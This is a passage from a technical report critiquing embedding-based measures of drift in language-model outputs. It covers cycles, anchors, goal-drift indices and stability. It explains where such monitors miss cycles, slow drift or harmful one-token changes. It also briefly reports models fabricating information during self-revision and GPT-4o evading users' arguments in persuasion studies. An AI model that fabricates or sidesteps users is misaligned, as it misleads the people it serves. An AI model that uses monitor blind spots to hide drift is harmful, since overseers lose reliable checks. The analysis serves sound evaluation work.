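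Suppose one person names 30 animals in a minute, with Euclidean steps averaging 0.5, and another names 10, with steps averaging 0.8. The second person moves farther per item, but the first moves farther per minute (14.5 units versus 7.2). Similarly, a chatbot that writes long replies may change more per turn but less per token than one that writes short replies.

Toro-Hernández and colleagues also compute acceleration, the change in the velocity vector from one step to the next. If every step has length v and the path turns by an angle φ, the acceleration has size 2v sin(φ/2), so longer steps raise it even when the path turns no more sharply. The turning angle itself does not depend on step length. In their Spanish, English and Italian data, acceleration followed nearly the same pattern as velocity, which suggests that it added little information beyond velocity.

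A turning angle near 0° means that the outputs keep moving in one direction, and 180° means that each step reverses the direction of the last. If the outputs scatter at random around a fixed center, the typical angle is about 120°, so an average near 120° is not evidence of drift. This angle follows from treating each output as the center plus a deviation of length s, with the deviations at right angles to one another, as independent deviations nearly are in high dimensions. Each step is then the difference between two deviations and has squared length 2s². Consecutive steps share one deviation with opposite signs, so their dot product is −s² and the cosine of the angle between them is −1/2, which corresponds to 120°.

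### Why cosine distances should not be summed

For three unit vectors at 0°, 30° and 60°, each step has a cosine distance of 1 − cos 30° = 0.134, so the two steps add up to 0.268. The cosine distance between the endpoints is 1 − cos 60° = 0.5, nearly twice that sum.

This breaks the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour can't be shorter than the direct route. Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, notes that cosine distance fails the rule, while the angle and the Euclidean distance between unit vectors both satisfy it. In the example, the angles add up to exactly 60°. The Euclidean steps are 0.518 each and add up to 1.035, slightly more than the displacement of 1.

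Cosine distance violates the triangle inequality because it grows quadratically at small angles, which is also why the steps of the school-meals run looked so small. *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations* (2012) proves more generally that any increasing function of the angle that starts at zero and curves upward there violates the inequality. Dividing cosine distance by two, as Sahoo and colleagues do, therefore doesn't help.

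The error grows as the steps become finer. Here is the same 60° path with different numbers of equal steps:

| Number of steps | Sum of cosine distances | Sum of angles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 60° |
| 2 | 0.268 | 60° |
| 6 | 0.091 | 60° |
| 60 | 0.009 | 60° |

A researcher who recorded the outputs more often would find a shorter path, and in the limit no path at all.

Euclidean distance avoids this problem, as it did in the school-meals run, but the angle has the advantage of measuring distance along the surface of the sphere on which unit vectors lie, while Euclidean distance cuts through the inside. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) describes the angle as the "geodesic path length between points on a sphere", meaning the length of the shortest route along the surface. Dividing displacement by path length, both in angles, gives 1 for a trajectory that takes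 this route and less for any detour. With Euclidean distances, the ratio in the example is 0.97, even though the path makes no detour.

Schubert's inequalities also show that step distances only give a range for displacement. If two steps have angles a and b that add up to no more than 180°, the angle between the endpoints can be anything from the difference between a and b to their sum. After two 30° steps, for example, the output may be anywhere from 0° to 60° from where it started.

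### Two loops from one sentence

Researchers most want to distinguish three regimes, which are settling, cycling and wandering. Tacheny tried to distinguish them with agentic loops, in which a model's output becomes its next input. Both loops used deepseek-r1:8b, a model small enough to run locally, and started from the sentence "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations." In the rewriting loop, whose similarities appeared earlier in this report, Tacheny asked the model for a slightly more fluent version with exactly the same meaning. In the negation loop, Tacheny asked it to summarize the text in one sentence and then negate its main idea "in an abstract way". Tacheny reports one run of 50 iterations for each prompt, at a temperature of 0.8.

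Tacheny (2026), in *Calibrated Similarity for Reliable Geometric Analysis of Embedding Spaces*, explains how raw cosines were converted to these similarities using human ratings. With the encoder used for the loops, raw cosines ranked pairs of sentences much as people did (a rank correlation of 0.84) but were too high by 0.079 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The conversion uses isotonic regression, which fits the ratings as closely as possible with a curve that never falls as the cosine rises. If cosines of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 had ratings of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the method would keep 0.3 for the first and give the other two their average, 0.45.

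The average error after calibration was zero because isotonic regression guarantees this on the pairs used for fitting. When Tacheny applied the curve to two other collections of rated sentence pairs, it made this encoder's scores worse. The average gap between scores and ratings, computed over groups of pairs with similar scores, rose from 0.056 to 0.083 on one collection and from 0.031 to 0.124 on the other. This may be because the ratings in those collections measured relatedness rather than similarity. Calibration did make different encoders more comparable. A raw cosine of 0.8 had corresponded to a human rating of 0.763 for one encoder and 0.189 for another. However, a calibrated value is not the cosine of an angle, so readers cannot compute a path length from the published loop figures.

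| | Rewriting loop | Negation loop |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the previous text ("local drift") | 0.82 to 0.95 | Mostly 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Similarity to the first text ("global drift") | Settles near 0.75 | Mostly below 0.2 |
| Clusters found at tight, medium and loose settings | 5, 2 and 1 | None |

A cluster is a stretch of consecutive iterations in which each text has a similarity of at least 0.8 to the previous one and a calibrated distance from the stretch's average embedding below 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the setting. The algorithm allows up to two violations in a row. Tacheny calls a loop contractive if it settles in one cluster, oscillatory if it alternates among a few recurring clusters, and exploratory if it keeps moving without settling. By these definitions, the rewriting loop was contractive and the negation loop was exploratory.

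The texts of the negation loop suggest a different classification. From iteration 20 to iteration 50, every even-numbered text presents reality or truth as fluid, subjective or chaotic, and every odd-numbered text presents it as fixed, objective or ordered. For example, iteration 48 describes chaos, iteration 49 order, and iteration 50 chaos again. The cluster algorithm could not have detected this pattern because it needs consecutive texts to be similar, and a loop that alternates at every iteration never produces two similar texts in a row. Comparing each text with the one two iterations earlier would be a better test. The theme also shifted from whether reality is subjective to whether it is orderly, so the run probably combines a cycle with some wandering.

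The rewriting loop is contractive only in a loose sense. At the loosest clustering setting, the single cluster excludes 13 of the 51 texts as outliers. At the tightest, the spread within clusters rises from 0.040 in the third cluster to 0.097 in the fourth, although Tacheny describes it as steadily decreasing. Consecutive texts also continued to differ until the end. Without repeated rewrites of one text to establish a noise floor, it isn't clear how much of this movement is sampling noise.

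The instruction to keep the meaning exactly the same also failed. By the last iteration, the sentence referred to connections across "time zones" instead of music's power to connect generations, and it included a new claim about shared emotional experience. Its similarity to the original was about 0.75, still above Tacheny's threshold of 0.65 for calling two texts similar with high confidence. Of the pairs that people rated as highly similar, 95% scored above that threshold. But less similar pairs can score above it too, so passing it doesn't show that two texts are probably close in meaning.

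Tacheny concludes that the prompt determines the regime. The difference between the two runs is large, and a request to negate everything is unlikely to produce small steps. However, one run per prompt, with one model, one starting sentence and one encoder, can't establish that this holds in general.

### Slow drift, cycles and repeated errors

Three hypothetical runs of 12 steps show how the measures can mislead. In the first, the output's embedding moves 5° in the same direction at every step. In the second, the output alternates between two versions whose embeddings are 60° apart. In the third, the output never changes.

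| | Slow drift | Two-step cycle | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step distance | 0.004 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Path length | 60° | 720° | 0° |
| Displacement after 12 steps | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Turning angle | 5° | 180° | Undefined |
| Angle to the output two steps earlier | 10° | 0° | 0° |

(The slow drift has a turning angle of 5° and not 0° because straight steps between points on a curved surface must bend slightly.)

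Judged by step distance alone, the cycle would seem the most serious change and the drift would barely register. Sampling noise makes the drift even harder to see. Suppose repeated answers to the same prompt differ by 20°, with the noise at right angles to the drift. The average step is then 20.6° with the drift and 20.0° without it, so telling them apart would take many steps. Path length doesn't help, because most of its total of about 247° is noise. Displacement is 62° with the drift and 20° without it, so comparing outputs many steps apart detects slow drift much better than comparing neighbors.

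Cycles of this kind do occur in practice. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase English texts for 15 rounds, each round starting from the previous result. They measured change by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Their periodicity score is 1 minus the average edit distance between texts two rounds apart:

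τ = 1 − [d(T₃, T₁) + d(T₄, T₂) + … + d(T_M, T_{M−2})] / (M − 2)

Here Tᵢ is the text after round i, d is the edit distance and M is the number of rounds. On English sentences the score was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5 7B. A text that stopped changing would also score 1, so the score can't distinguish a cycle from a text that has settled. To tell them apart, Wang and colleagues compared the texts from every pair of rounds. Odd-numbered versions resembled one another, as did even-numbered ones, but versions from different groups were less alike.

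A more demanding prompt, which asked GPT-4o mini for varied vocabulary and sentence structure, lowered the score on paragraphs from 0.80 to 0.67. Even then, versions two rounds apart differed by only 0.33 on average, compared with 0.68 for a direct paraphrase. Neither switching between models nor raising the temperature to 1.5 ended the cycle.

Wang and colleagues attribute the two-step cycle to paraphrasing being reversible. The previous round's text is a valid paraphrase of the current one, and the model assigns it a high probability. They probably strengthened the cycle by generating ten candidates in each round and keeping the most probable. Choosing among sampled candidates at random weakened it. When the model also had to avoid the preceding version, the cycle lengthened to three steps, so a monitor should compare outputs at several intervals, not just two steps apart.

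These results concern wording. Wang and colleagues also embedded the texts to check their meaning, and for most models similarity to the original held fairly steady after a drop in the first round, alternating only slightly. The embedding steps were therefore probably much smaller than the edits. Their translation task is closer to the invented cycle. The text alternated between English and Chinese, and they set the distance between languages to the maximum of 1, so every step was as large as possible. Yet versions two steps apart differed by only 0.13 on average. A monitor based on step distance would show large changes throughout, even though the text kept returning to almost the same form.

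A cycle can also hide a slower loss of meaning. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a paragraph about Australia alternates between "fair compensation" in odd-numbered rounds and "fair pay" in even-numbered ones. Meanwhile, its conclusion weakens from calling Australia the best country in the world to calling it one of the most remarkable places on Earth, and the original claim doesn't return in the seven rounds they print.

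Step distance also cannot detect a repeated error. If a model answers 398 every time someone asks for 17 × 24, its step distance is zero, just as it would be if the model kept giving the correct answer, 408. The step distance rises when the model corrects itself, so an alarm set to detect change would not go off while the model repeated the error but could go off when the model corrected it.

### How the text is cut into steps

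The measured rate also depends on how often the researcher samples the outputs. In the invented two-step cycle, recording every output gives 60° per step, while recording every second output gives 0°. A researcher whose log keeps only the result of each "draft, then revise" pair could therefore miss a cycle.

Cutting the text into smaller pieces usually makes the path longer. If a piece's embedding is the average of its token vectors, and these vary independently around a mean set by the topic, the noise in the embedding falls with the square root of the number of tokens. Pieces a quarter as long therefore have twice as much noise, and there are four times as many steps, so noise alone produces a path about eight times as long. Real token vectors are not independent, so the exact factor will differ. Path lengths are comparable only when the pieces have similar lengths. Small pieces also pick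 up the normal structure of a reply, such as a shift from a summary to a list of sources, which counts as movement when each paragraph is a step but not when the whole reply is.

Researchers can also embed everything written so far instead of just the latest piece. Toro-Hernández and colleagues did this for their main analysis, so if "dog" followed "cat", they embedded "cat" and then "cat dog". This captures context, but it makes later steps smaller. If the embedding were a simple average of the items, the twentieth item would move it by only a twentieth of the distance between that item and the average of the first nineteen. Speed would appear to fall throughout the list even if every new item were equally unexpected. Embedding a whole conversation after each turn has the same effect.

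Toro-Hernández and colleagues found that cumulative embeddings worked better for lists of about 20 items and separate embeddings worked better for lists of about five. They judged each method by how well its measures distinguished groups of people or types of concept, which doesn't show which method gives the right rate. In their Spanish data, patients with Parkinson's disease or frontotemporal dementia had larger average steps than healthy participants. Since the first steps in a cumulative trajectory tend to be the largest, a group that produced shorter lists would have a larger average step for that reason alone. Comparing the groups over the same number of items would remove this effect.

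## Similarity to a fixed goal or starting point

Comparing every output with one fixed text, the anchor, can reveal slow drift that barely shows up in step distance. The result depends on the anchor, so a run that looks steady when compared with one text can show large drift when compared with another.

| Anchor | What similarity to it can indicate | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The goal's wording | Whether the output is still about the task | Finished work may not resemble the request |
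| The first output | How much the output has changed | Correcting a mistake counts as drift |
| A reference answer | Whether the output resembles a known good answer | Good answers differ, and wrong ones can look like the reference |

Some studies measure drift without an anchor text. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, by Arike, Donoway and colleagues, and its follow-up, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), judge agents by their actions. *Drift No More?* (2025) measures how far a model diverges from a second model that keeps to the goal.

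### A goal and the work that fulfils it

A goal is usually an instruction, and the work that fulfils it is often a different kind of text. If someone asks an agent to find out why a shop's checkout page crashes and fix it, the ideal result is a few lines of code that may not contain the words "checkout" or "crash". The agent's opening message, "I'll find out why the checkout page crashes and fix it", nearly copies the request, although the agent hasn't done anything yet.

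Similarity to the goal would probably start high, fall while the agent reads error logs and edits code, and rise again when it reports back. The fall in the middle is a sign of progress. An agent that kept restating its plan would have a higher and steadier curve. To account for this, a run can be compared with earlier successful runs at the same stage. If successful agents typically have a similarity of 0.3 to the goal while editing code, then a score of 0.3 at that stage is not a concern.

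### How a flat curve can hide movement

Even when a goal and its outputs are the same kind of text, similarity to the goal leaves most of an output's position undetermined. If all embeddings have length 1, an output with similarity s to the goal g can be written as

e = s g + √(1 − s²) p

where p is a vector of length 1 at right angles to g. The similarity s gives no information about the direction of p. For two outputs with the same s,

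cos(e₁, e₂) = s² + (1 − s²) cos(p₁, p₂)

If two outputs each have cosine similarity s to the goal, their similarity to each other can be anything from 2s² − 1 to 1, because their components perpendicular to the goal can point in the same direction, opposite directions or anything in between. For s = 0.7, the lower limit is 2 × 0.49 − 1 = −0.02. In two dimensions, with the goal at (1, 0), the outputs (0.7, 0.714) and (0.7, −0.714) reach this limit. They lie on opposite sides of the goal, each about 46° from it, and are about 91° apart.

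A curve can therefore stay at 0.7 whether the output never changes or alternates between two texts with nothing in common.

| Similarity of both outputs to the goal | Lowest possible similarity to each other | Similarity if p₁ and p₂ are at right angles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | −0.02 | 0.49 |
| 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The right-hand column is more realistic for outputs whose differences from the goal are independent. Outputs from a single run usually share a topic and style, so they will often be even closer to each other.

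The limit comes from adding angles, which Schubert shows gives a tighter bound than adding Euclidean distances. In the example, each output is a straight-line distance of √0.6 ≈ 0.775 from the goal, so the two outputs are at most 1.549 apart. That would allow a cosine as low as −0.20, but no two outputs at this distance from the goal can have a cosine that low.

The same limit applies when the anchor is the first output or a reference answer. Researchers can avoid it by also comparing the outputs with one another, as Wang and colleagues did with the texts from every pair of paraphrasing rounds.

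### Goals that change during the conversation

Comparing outputs to a fixed anchor also assumes the goal stays the same. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) notes that users rarely state everything they want at the start, but reveal and revise it as they go. The first message is therefore at best an incomplete anchor.

If the user changes the goal, a model that follows the new request would appear to drift from a fixed anchor, while the outputs of a model that wrongly continues with the old request would stay close to it. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) tested models on conversations with growing amounts of outdated information about what the user wanted. Claude Opus 4.7 earned full credit on 59.2% of the undisturbed tasks but only 18.4% of the hardest ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 58.4% to 20.0%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash from 63.2% to 26.4%. Conversation length explains little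 of the decline, since extra turns that left the final request unchanged had a much smaller effect.

*Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift* (2026) offers a way to detect such changes without embeddings. It studies conversations in which a model turns a user's questions into database queries, and it represents what the user wants at each point as a set of commitments taken from the query. The user's intent has drifted if at least one commitment from before is missing afterwards:

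S_before ⊄ S_after

If someone asks for orders from Spain and then adds "only this year", the intent hasn't drifted, because they have kept every commitment. Changing Spain to Portugal withdraws a commitment, so it counts as drift. This test would catch a one-word change that hardly moves an embedding, but it requires a goal precise enough to write as a query.

### A score that can only rise

*Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment*, a workshop paper, proposes an Intent Drift Score that combines semantic, structural and temporal signals to measure how a conversation gradually departs from what the user wanted. According to the paper, the score correlates with human ratings at above 0.82 and detects drift much earlier than BLEU and ROUGE, two older measures that count word sequences shared with a reference text.

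The paper calls the score "prefix-monotone". A prefix is the opening part of a conversation, such as the first five turns. In the usual mathematical sense, a monotone drift score can rise or stay level as the prefix gets longer, but it can't fall.

Here are two simple scores with this property, computed for an invented conversation that leaves its goal at the third turn and then returns.

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
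|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the goal | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Highest distance so far | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Running total | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

Neither score shows the recovery, so an operator who corrected the model after the third turn couldn't use them to tell whether the correction had worked. The same problem would arise if the user changed the goal and later changed it back.

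A score that never falls is still useful as an alarm, because a later return to the topic can't erase a serious lapse. But harmless distances also add to the running total. A conversation that stays at a distance of 0.1 would reach 0.9 after nine turns, the same total as the lapse in the example, and would eventually cross any fixed threshold.

Monotonicity also makes the 0.82 correlation with human ratings harder to interpret. If people see more drift in longer conversations, any score that accumulates with length will correlate with their ratings to some extent. Comparing conversations of equal length would show how much of the correlation comes from the content.

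### The Goal Drift Index

All four components of Sahoo and colleagues' Goal Drift Index compare the current response with the first one or with a baseline distribution, rather than with the goal, despite the index's name. Sahoo and colleagues chose a fixed baseline instead of the preceding response so that noisy changes between cycles wouldn't mask long-term drift.

| Component | Weight | What it measures |
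|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 0.38 | Half the cosine distance between the two responses' averaged hidden states |
| Distributional | 0.29 | Wasserstein distance between baseline and current embeddings |
| Structural | 0.21 | Average relative change in features such as length, line count and code blocks |
| Lexical | 0.12 | Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two responses' token frequencies |

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match the other set. The scaled Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 when two texts use the same tokens in the same proportions and 1 when they share no tokens. The index is the weighted sum of the four components, and a run stops if the index exceeds 0.44.

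The semantic component cannot trigger this alarm alone because it adds at most 0.38 to the index, and only if the two vectors point in exactly opposite directions. Two responses with a cosine similarity of 0 have a halved distance of 0.5, which adds 0.19.

The distributional component partly repeats the semantic one, since both use embeddings. If each set contains a single response, the Wasserstein distance is just the distance between the two embeddings. Components based on embeddings therefore carry 67% of the total weight. These embeddings are averages of a language model's hidden states, and the definition doesn't mention any extra training of the kind Sentence-BERT needed, so they may track meaning poorly.

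The structural component treats growth and shrinkage differently. It divides the change in each feature by the feature's original value and caps the result at 1, so doubling a response's length scores 1 and halving it scores 0.5.

### Whether the index can tell improvement from drift

Sahoo and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, revise its answers to improve them. Correcting an error moves an answer away from its first version, so the index will rise when such a revision succeeds.

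In an invented example, one model changes a single token in a correct 20-token answer and reverses its meaning. Another replaces a short, wrong answer with a longer, correct one in a new format. The distributional component in this example compares single responses by cosine distance.

| Component | One-token reversal | Correct rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Distributional | 0.04 | 0.40 |
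| Structural | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Lexical | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| **Goal Drift Index** | **0.03** | **0.44** |

The correct rewrite scores 0.441 before rounding, just enough to stop the run, while the harmful reversal barely registers.

The experiment covered 189 tasks, 63 from each of three benchmarks. HumanEval consists of Python programming tasks, TruthfulQA of questions that invite common misconceptions, and GSM8K of school mathematics problems. Sahoo and colleagues also checked each response against explicit constraints, such as producing valid code or not fabricating information.

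| | Code | Truthfulness | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean quality, first to last | 0.672 to 0.795 | 0.678 to 0.704 | 0.689 to 0.805 |
| Mean Goal Drift Index | 0.320 | 0.354 | 0.330 |
| Constraint violations | 0 | 170 | 0 |

The mean index is below 0.44 in all three domains, which Sahoo and colleagues take as evidence that the model improved while staying aligned. But the index hardly separates the domain where constraint checks found 170 violations, 91 of them fabrications, from the two where they found none. The truthfulness mean is only 0.034 above the code mean, and the standard deviation within each domain is about 0.12.

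Sahoo and colleagues conclude that gains in truthfulness have a higher alignment cost. The results would look the same if the model had reworded its truthfulness answers more without improving them much. To separate these explanations, one could compare the index for answers that went from wrong to right with that for answers that went from right to wrong. If the values are similar, the index measures the amount of change, not its direction.

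Their Capability Alignment Ratio can't show whether a higher index is worse, because dividing the gain in quality by the index already assumes that it is. The published ratios are also hard to reproduce. For truthfulness, the mean gain of 0.026 divided by the mean index of 0.354 is about 0.07, but the paper reports 0.599. An average of ratios can differ from a ratio of averages, but that seems unlikely to explain a factor of eight.

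The paper has other inconsistencies:

- It gives the share of tasks that converged as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another, both times as 173 of 189. The count matches 91.5%, but a figure caption repeats the lower value by putting the share that did not converge at 72.5%.
- It describes the calibration set, which determined the weights and the threshold, as six tasks in one place and 18 in others.
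- It reports 3,780 cycles in total, exactly 20 for each of the 189 tasks. Yet its stopping rules should have ended most runs at convergence, which took eight or nine cycles on average.
- It says mathematics had the lowest index, at 0.330, although code had 0.320.

These problems make it hard to tell what happened in the runs and weaken the case for 0.44 as a meaningful boundary. Sahoo and colleagues do acknowledge the main limitation of their anchor, which is that the index measures departure from misalignment if the original behavior is misaligned.

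### Using a reference answer

Measuring similarity to a reference answer can solve this problem only if responses become more similar to the reference as they become more correct. That may not hold, since the answer evaluator that Frias audited often accepted wrong answers.

A task also usually has more than one good answer. Two correct programs can use different methods, so a response that switches methods may become less similar to the reference without getting worse. Comparing each response with several varied references and keeping the highest similarity would reduce this problem, but it wouldn't help with wrong answers that resemble right ones.

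When a task has a checkable answer, checking it is better than measuring similarity to a reference. Sahoo and colleagues scored quality this way, by running tests on code and looking for exact matches in mathematics. Similarity to a reference is more useful for open-ended tasks such as summaries, as long as someone has shown that it agrees with human judgments on similar texts.

### Distance from the opening of a conversation

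In conversations between a person and a model, the anchor can come from either speaker. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) studied 616 people in the UK, most of whom talked aloud with GPT-4o about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. In one group, the model had no assigned position. In two others, it was instructed to maintain one side or the other. A control group recorded their views without talking to a model.

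Frantzi and colleagues embedded each turn with a small Sentence-BERT model and measured its cosine distance from two anchors. The first anchor, the opening context, combined each speaker's first three turns. The second, the user profile, combined everything the user said during the conversation.

Users moved further from the opening than the model did in all three groups. When the model argued that feminism had not gone far enough, its distance from the opening stayed fairly stable and later fell slightly. When it argued that feminism had gone too far, it drifted steadily away from the opening and from the user profile, but it also converged towards the user late in these conversations. Frantzi and colleagues interpret this combination of drift and convergence as local accommodation without a coherent overall argument.

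The evidence for this convergence is weak. Neither anchor is what the user has just said, so "convergence" presumably means that the two speakers' distance curves come together. But two speakers can be equally far from the opening and still far from each other, just as two outputs with similarity 0.7 to a goal can have almost no similarity to each other. Measuring the distance between each reply and the user's preceding turn would test the claim directly.

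The late part of the curves also comes from an unusual group of conversations. The average conversation had about 16 turns, but the curves run to 60, with wide confidence bands from turn 40 onwards. Conversations could last at most 12 minutes, so those that reached 60 turns averaged at most 12 seconds per turn, compared with about 39 seconds overall. Very short turns, such as "yes, exactly", may lie far from both anchors because they contain so little content.

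Both anchors also include some of the turns measured against them. The first six turns are part of the opening context, which makes their distances from it artificially small. Each user turn is part of the user profile, but the model's turns are not, which favors the user in any comparison of the two speakers. Leaving the measured turn out of the profile would remove this advantage.

Frantzi and colleagues describe the embedding analysis as exploratory, and their other measures are more informative. On an 11-point scale, GPT-4o shifted opinions by 0.96 points when it argued "not far enough" and by 0.38 points in the other direction when it argued "too far". They also used a second model, checked against human coders, to judge whether GPT-4o engaged with the reasons users gave. When users disagreed with it, GPT-4o engaged with their reasons in 82.7% of conversations when arguing "not far enough"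 and in 24.5% when arguing "too far". This difference is much stronger evidence of evasion than a rising distance from the opening, which could also come from a wider range of topics.

### When nothing of the start remains

A distance curve often rises and then levels off. This may mean that the output has settled. The curve also levels off when the output keeps changing after losing all connection with its starting point, because further changes don't make two unrelated texts any less related.

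*Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (Sana, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple process in which both outcomes occur. A masked language model, such as BERT, predicts a hidden token from the tokens around it. Each step of the process hides one randomly chosen token and replaces it with one drawn from the model's predictions, and the experiments ran for up to 10,000 steps. Each new text depends only on the current one and chance, so the process is a random walk through possible texts.

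One study measured the cosine distance between the embeddings of the current text and the first text. At a temperature of 1.4, the median number of steps needed to reach a distance of 1 grew in proportion to n log n, where n is the number of tokens. This matches the study's theory for walks that forget their starting point quickly, but the distance curve can also be flat for other reasons.

| Behavior of the walk | Distance from the start | Step distance |
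|---|---|---|
| It has forgotten its start and keeps moving | Flat and high | Large over many steps |
| It is caught in a trap | Flat at whatever distance the trap lies | Small |
| It is frozen near its start | Flat and close to 0 | Small |

At a temperature of 0.1, walks that began with a passage about rabies stayed at a distance of about 0.05 from it for thousands of steps and kept much of its meaning. Walks also got stuck at a temperature of 1. In 30 walks, Sana and colleagues found 17 traps, each a text or group of similar texts where the walk stayed for 671 steps on average. The longest of these was a row of 15 full stops, which lasted 4,950 steps. Another walk spent about 8,000 steps on a nonsensical claim about ornamental guacamole in England.

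A text caught in a trap can be as far from the starting text as a random text is, so distance from the start can't distinguish being stuck from wandering. The distance between consecutive texts can distinguish them if the researcher averages it over many steps, because a single step replaces at most one token and is always small.

Sana and colleagues used a classifier to check whether walks kept their original topic. It divided a total score of 1 among nine topics, so an even split would give each topic 0.111. They ran ten walks for each of five starting topics. After 10,000 steps, the score for the original topic had fallen from 0.834 to 0.037 for food, but only from 0.763 to 0.204 for sport. The food walks had therefore lost their topic, while the sport walks may have kept some trace of theirs, although ten walks are too few to be sure.

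The classifier also detected topic changes that a flat distance curve would not show. Of the 50 walks, 46 had a politics score above 0.111 at some point, though none started with politics. By the last step, the average politics score was above that level only for the walks that began with food, and the others had mostly passed through political text to other topics.

A more direct test of forgetting is to start two walks from different texts and make their random choices agree as often as possible. Once both walks reach the same text, that text contains no information about which start it came from. With RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, the walks met quickly only above a temperature of roughly 1.5 to 2, and longer texts needed higher temperatures.

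Researchers can't easily do this with a commercial chatbot, but they can compare each late output with its own starting text and with the starting texts of other runs. If the average distance is 0.80 to an output's own starting text and 0.81 to the others, almost nothing measurable remains of the start, whereas 0.60 and 0.81 would show that some of it remains.

For revisions of an answer, the other runs should start from the same question, because even independent answers to one question share a topic. The Goal Drift Index, for example, rose at first and leveled off between cycles 3 and 5, at around 0.35 for code and mathematics. The model may have settled on a final answer by then. But it was sampling at a temperature of about 0.7, so it may instead have kept producing new answers that were no closer to the first than a fresh attempt would be. Comparing the plateau with the average index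 between independent first answers to the same task would help distinguish these explanations. A plateau well below that average would mean that the revisions still retained something specific to the first answer.

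## Stability: settling, cycling and sensitivity to small changes

"Stable" can refer to at least four properties of a run, and a run can have some of them without the others. Researchers often call a run stable when its distance curve levels off.

| Property | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| Staying constant | Compare outputs one, two and more steps apart, and check that all the distances are close to the noise floor |
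| Staying within bounds | Check that no output goes further than a set distance from the center of the run |
| Returning after a disturbance | Insert something foreign, such as an off-topic reply, and see whether later outputs come back |
| Similar paths from similar starts | Change the start slightly, run again and compare the two runs step by step |

A recording of one run is enough to check the first two properties, but the others usually require an experiment. For example, a model whose only task is to copy its previous answer produces constant outputs. But if someone slips an error into the tenth answer, the model copies the error from then on, so the run doesn't return to the original answer.

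A run can also stay within bounds and still be very sensitive to its starting point. In another invented loop, a single angle describes each output's embedding. If the angle is below 30°, the next angle is double the current one. Otherwise, the next angle is 120° minus double the current one. The angle never leaves the range from 0° to 60°.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
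| Run A | 10° | 20° | 40° | 40° | 40° | 40° | 40° | 40° | 40° |
| Run B | 11° | 22° | 44° | 32° | 56° | 8° | 16° | 32° | 56° |
| Gap | 1° | 2° | 4° | 8° | 16° | 32° | 24° | 8° | 16° |

Run A is unstable, although it looks stable on its own because it stays at 40° from step 2 onwards. If it were pushed from 40° to 41°, it would move to 38°, 44° and then 32° instead of returning to 40°. Run B, which started 1° away from run A, ends up cycling through four angles.

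Showing that a run stays within bounds means little unless its outputs stay in a region much smaller than the one unrelated texts occupy. Cosine distance cannot exceed 2, so every run is bounded in a trivial sense.

### Divergence from a model that keeps to the goal

*Drift No More?* studies bounds and return with a measure that has no upper limit. At each turn t, the researchers compare two sets of probabilities for what comes next, given the same conversation so far. One set, q, comes from the model under test, and the other, p, comes from a reference model that should keep to the goal. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

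D_t = D_KL(q_t ‖ p_t) = Σ q_t(y) ln [q_t(y) / p_t(y)]

The sum runs over the possible continuations y, and the divergence is zero only when both models give every continuation the same probability. Suppose a simulated customer is about to say either "cancel" or "exchange". If the test model gives these words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the reference gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 = 0.37. If the reference instead gives them 0.01 and 0.99, the divergence rises to 3.82.

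The usual expectation is that D_t keeps growing as a conversation gets longer. The paper proposes a different model:

D_{t+1} = D_t + g_t(D_t) + η_t − δ_t

Here g_t is the systematic change, η_t is random noise of limited size, and δ_t ≥ 0 is the effect of a corrective step, such as a reminder of the goal. The equilibrium D* is the level at which the expected change is zero. If g_t is positive below D* and negative above it, it acts as a restoring force.

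For example, suppose there is no noise and g(D) = 0.5 × (10 − D), so each turn closes half the gap between D and 10. A reminder after turn 4 has an effect of δ = 3.

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 2 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9.5 | 9.75 | 9.88 |
| Reminder with a one-off effect | 2 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 6.5 | 8.25 | 9.13 |
| Reminder with a lasting effect | 2 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 6.5 | 5.25 | 4.63 |

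A one-off effect of the reminder wears off within a few turns, while a lasting effect lowers the settling level, in this case from 10 to 4. A lasting effect is plausible in a real conversation because the reminder stays in the history.

The paper also gives a bound on the distance from equilibrium:

|D_t − D*| ≤ λ^t |D_0 − D*| + (ε − δ̄) / (1 − λ)

Here λ is between 0 and 1, ε is the largest possible noise and δ̄ is the average effect of reminders. The bound can't be right when reminders are strong enough that δ̄ is larger than ε, because the right-hand side eventually becomes negative and a distance can't be negative. The paper describes the result as illustrative, and the recurrence doesn't depend on it.

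### What the reminders changed

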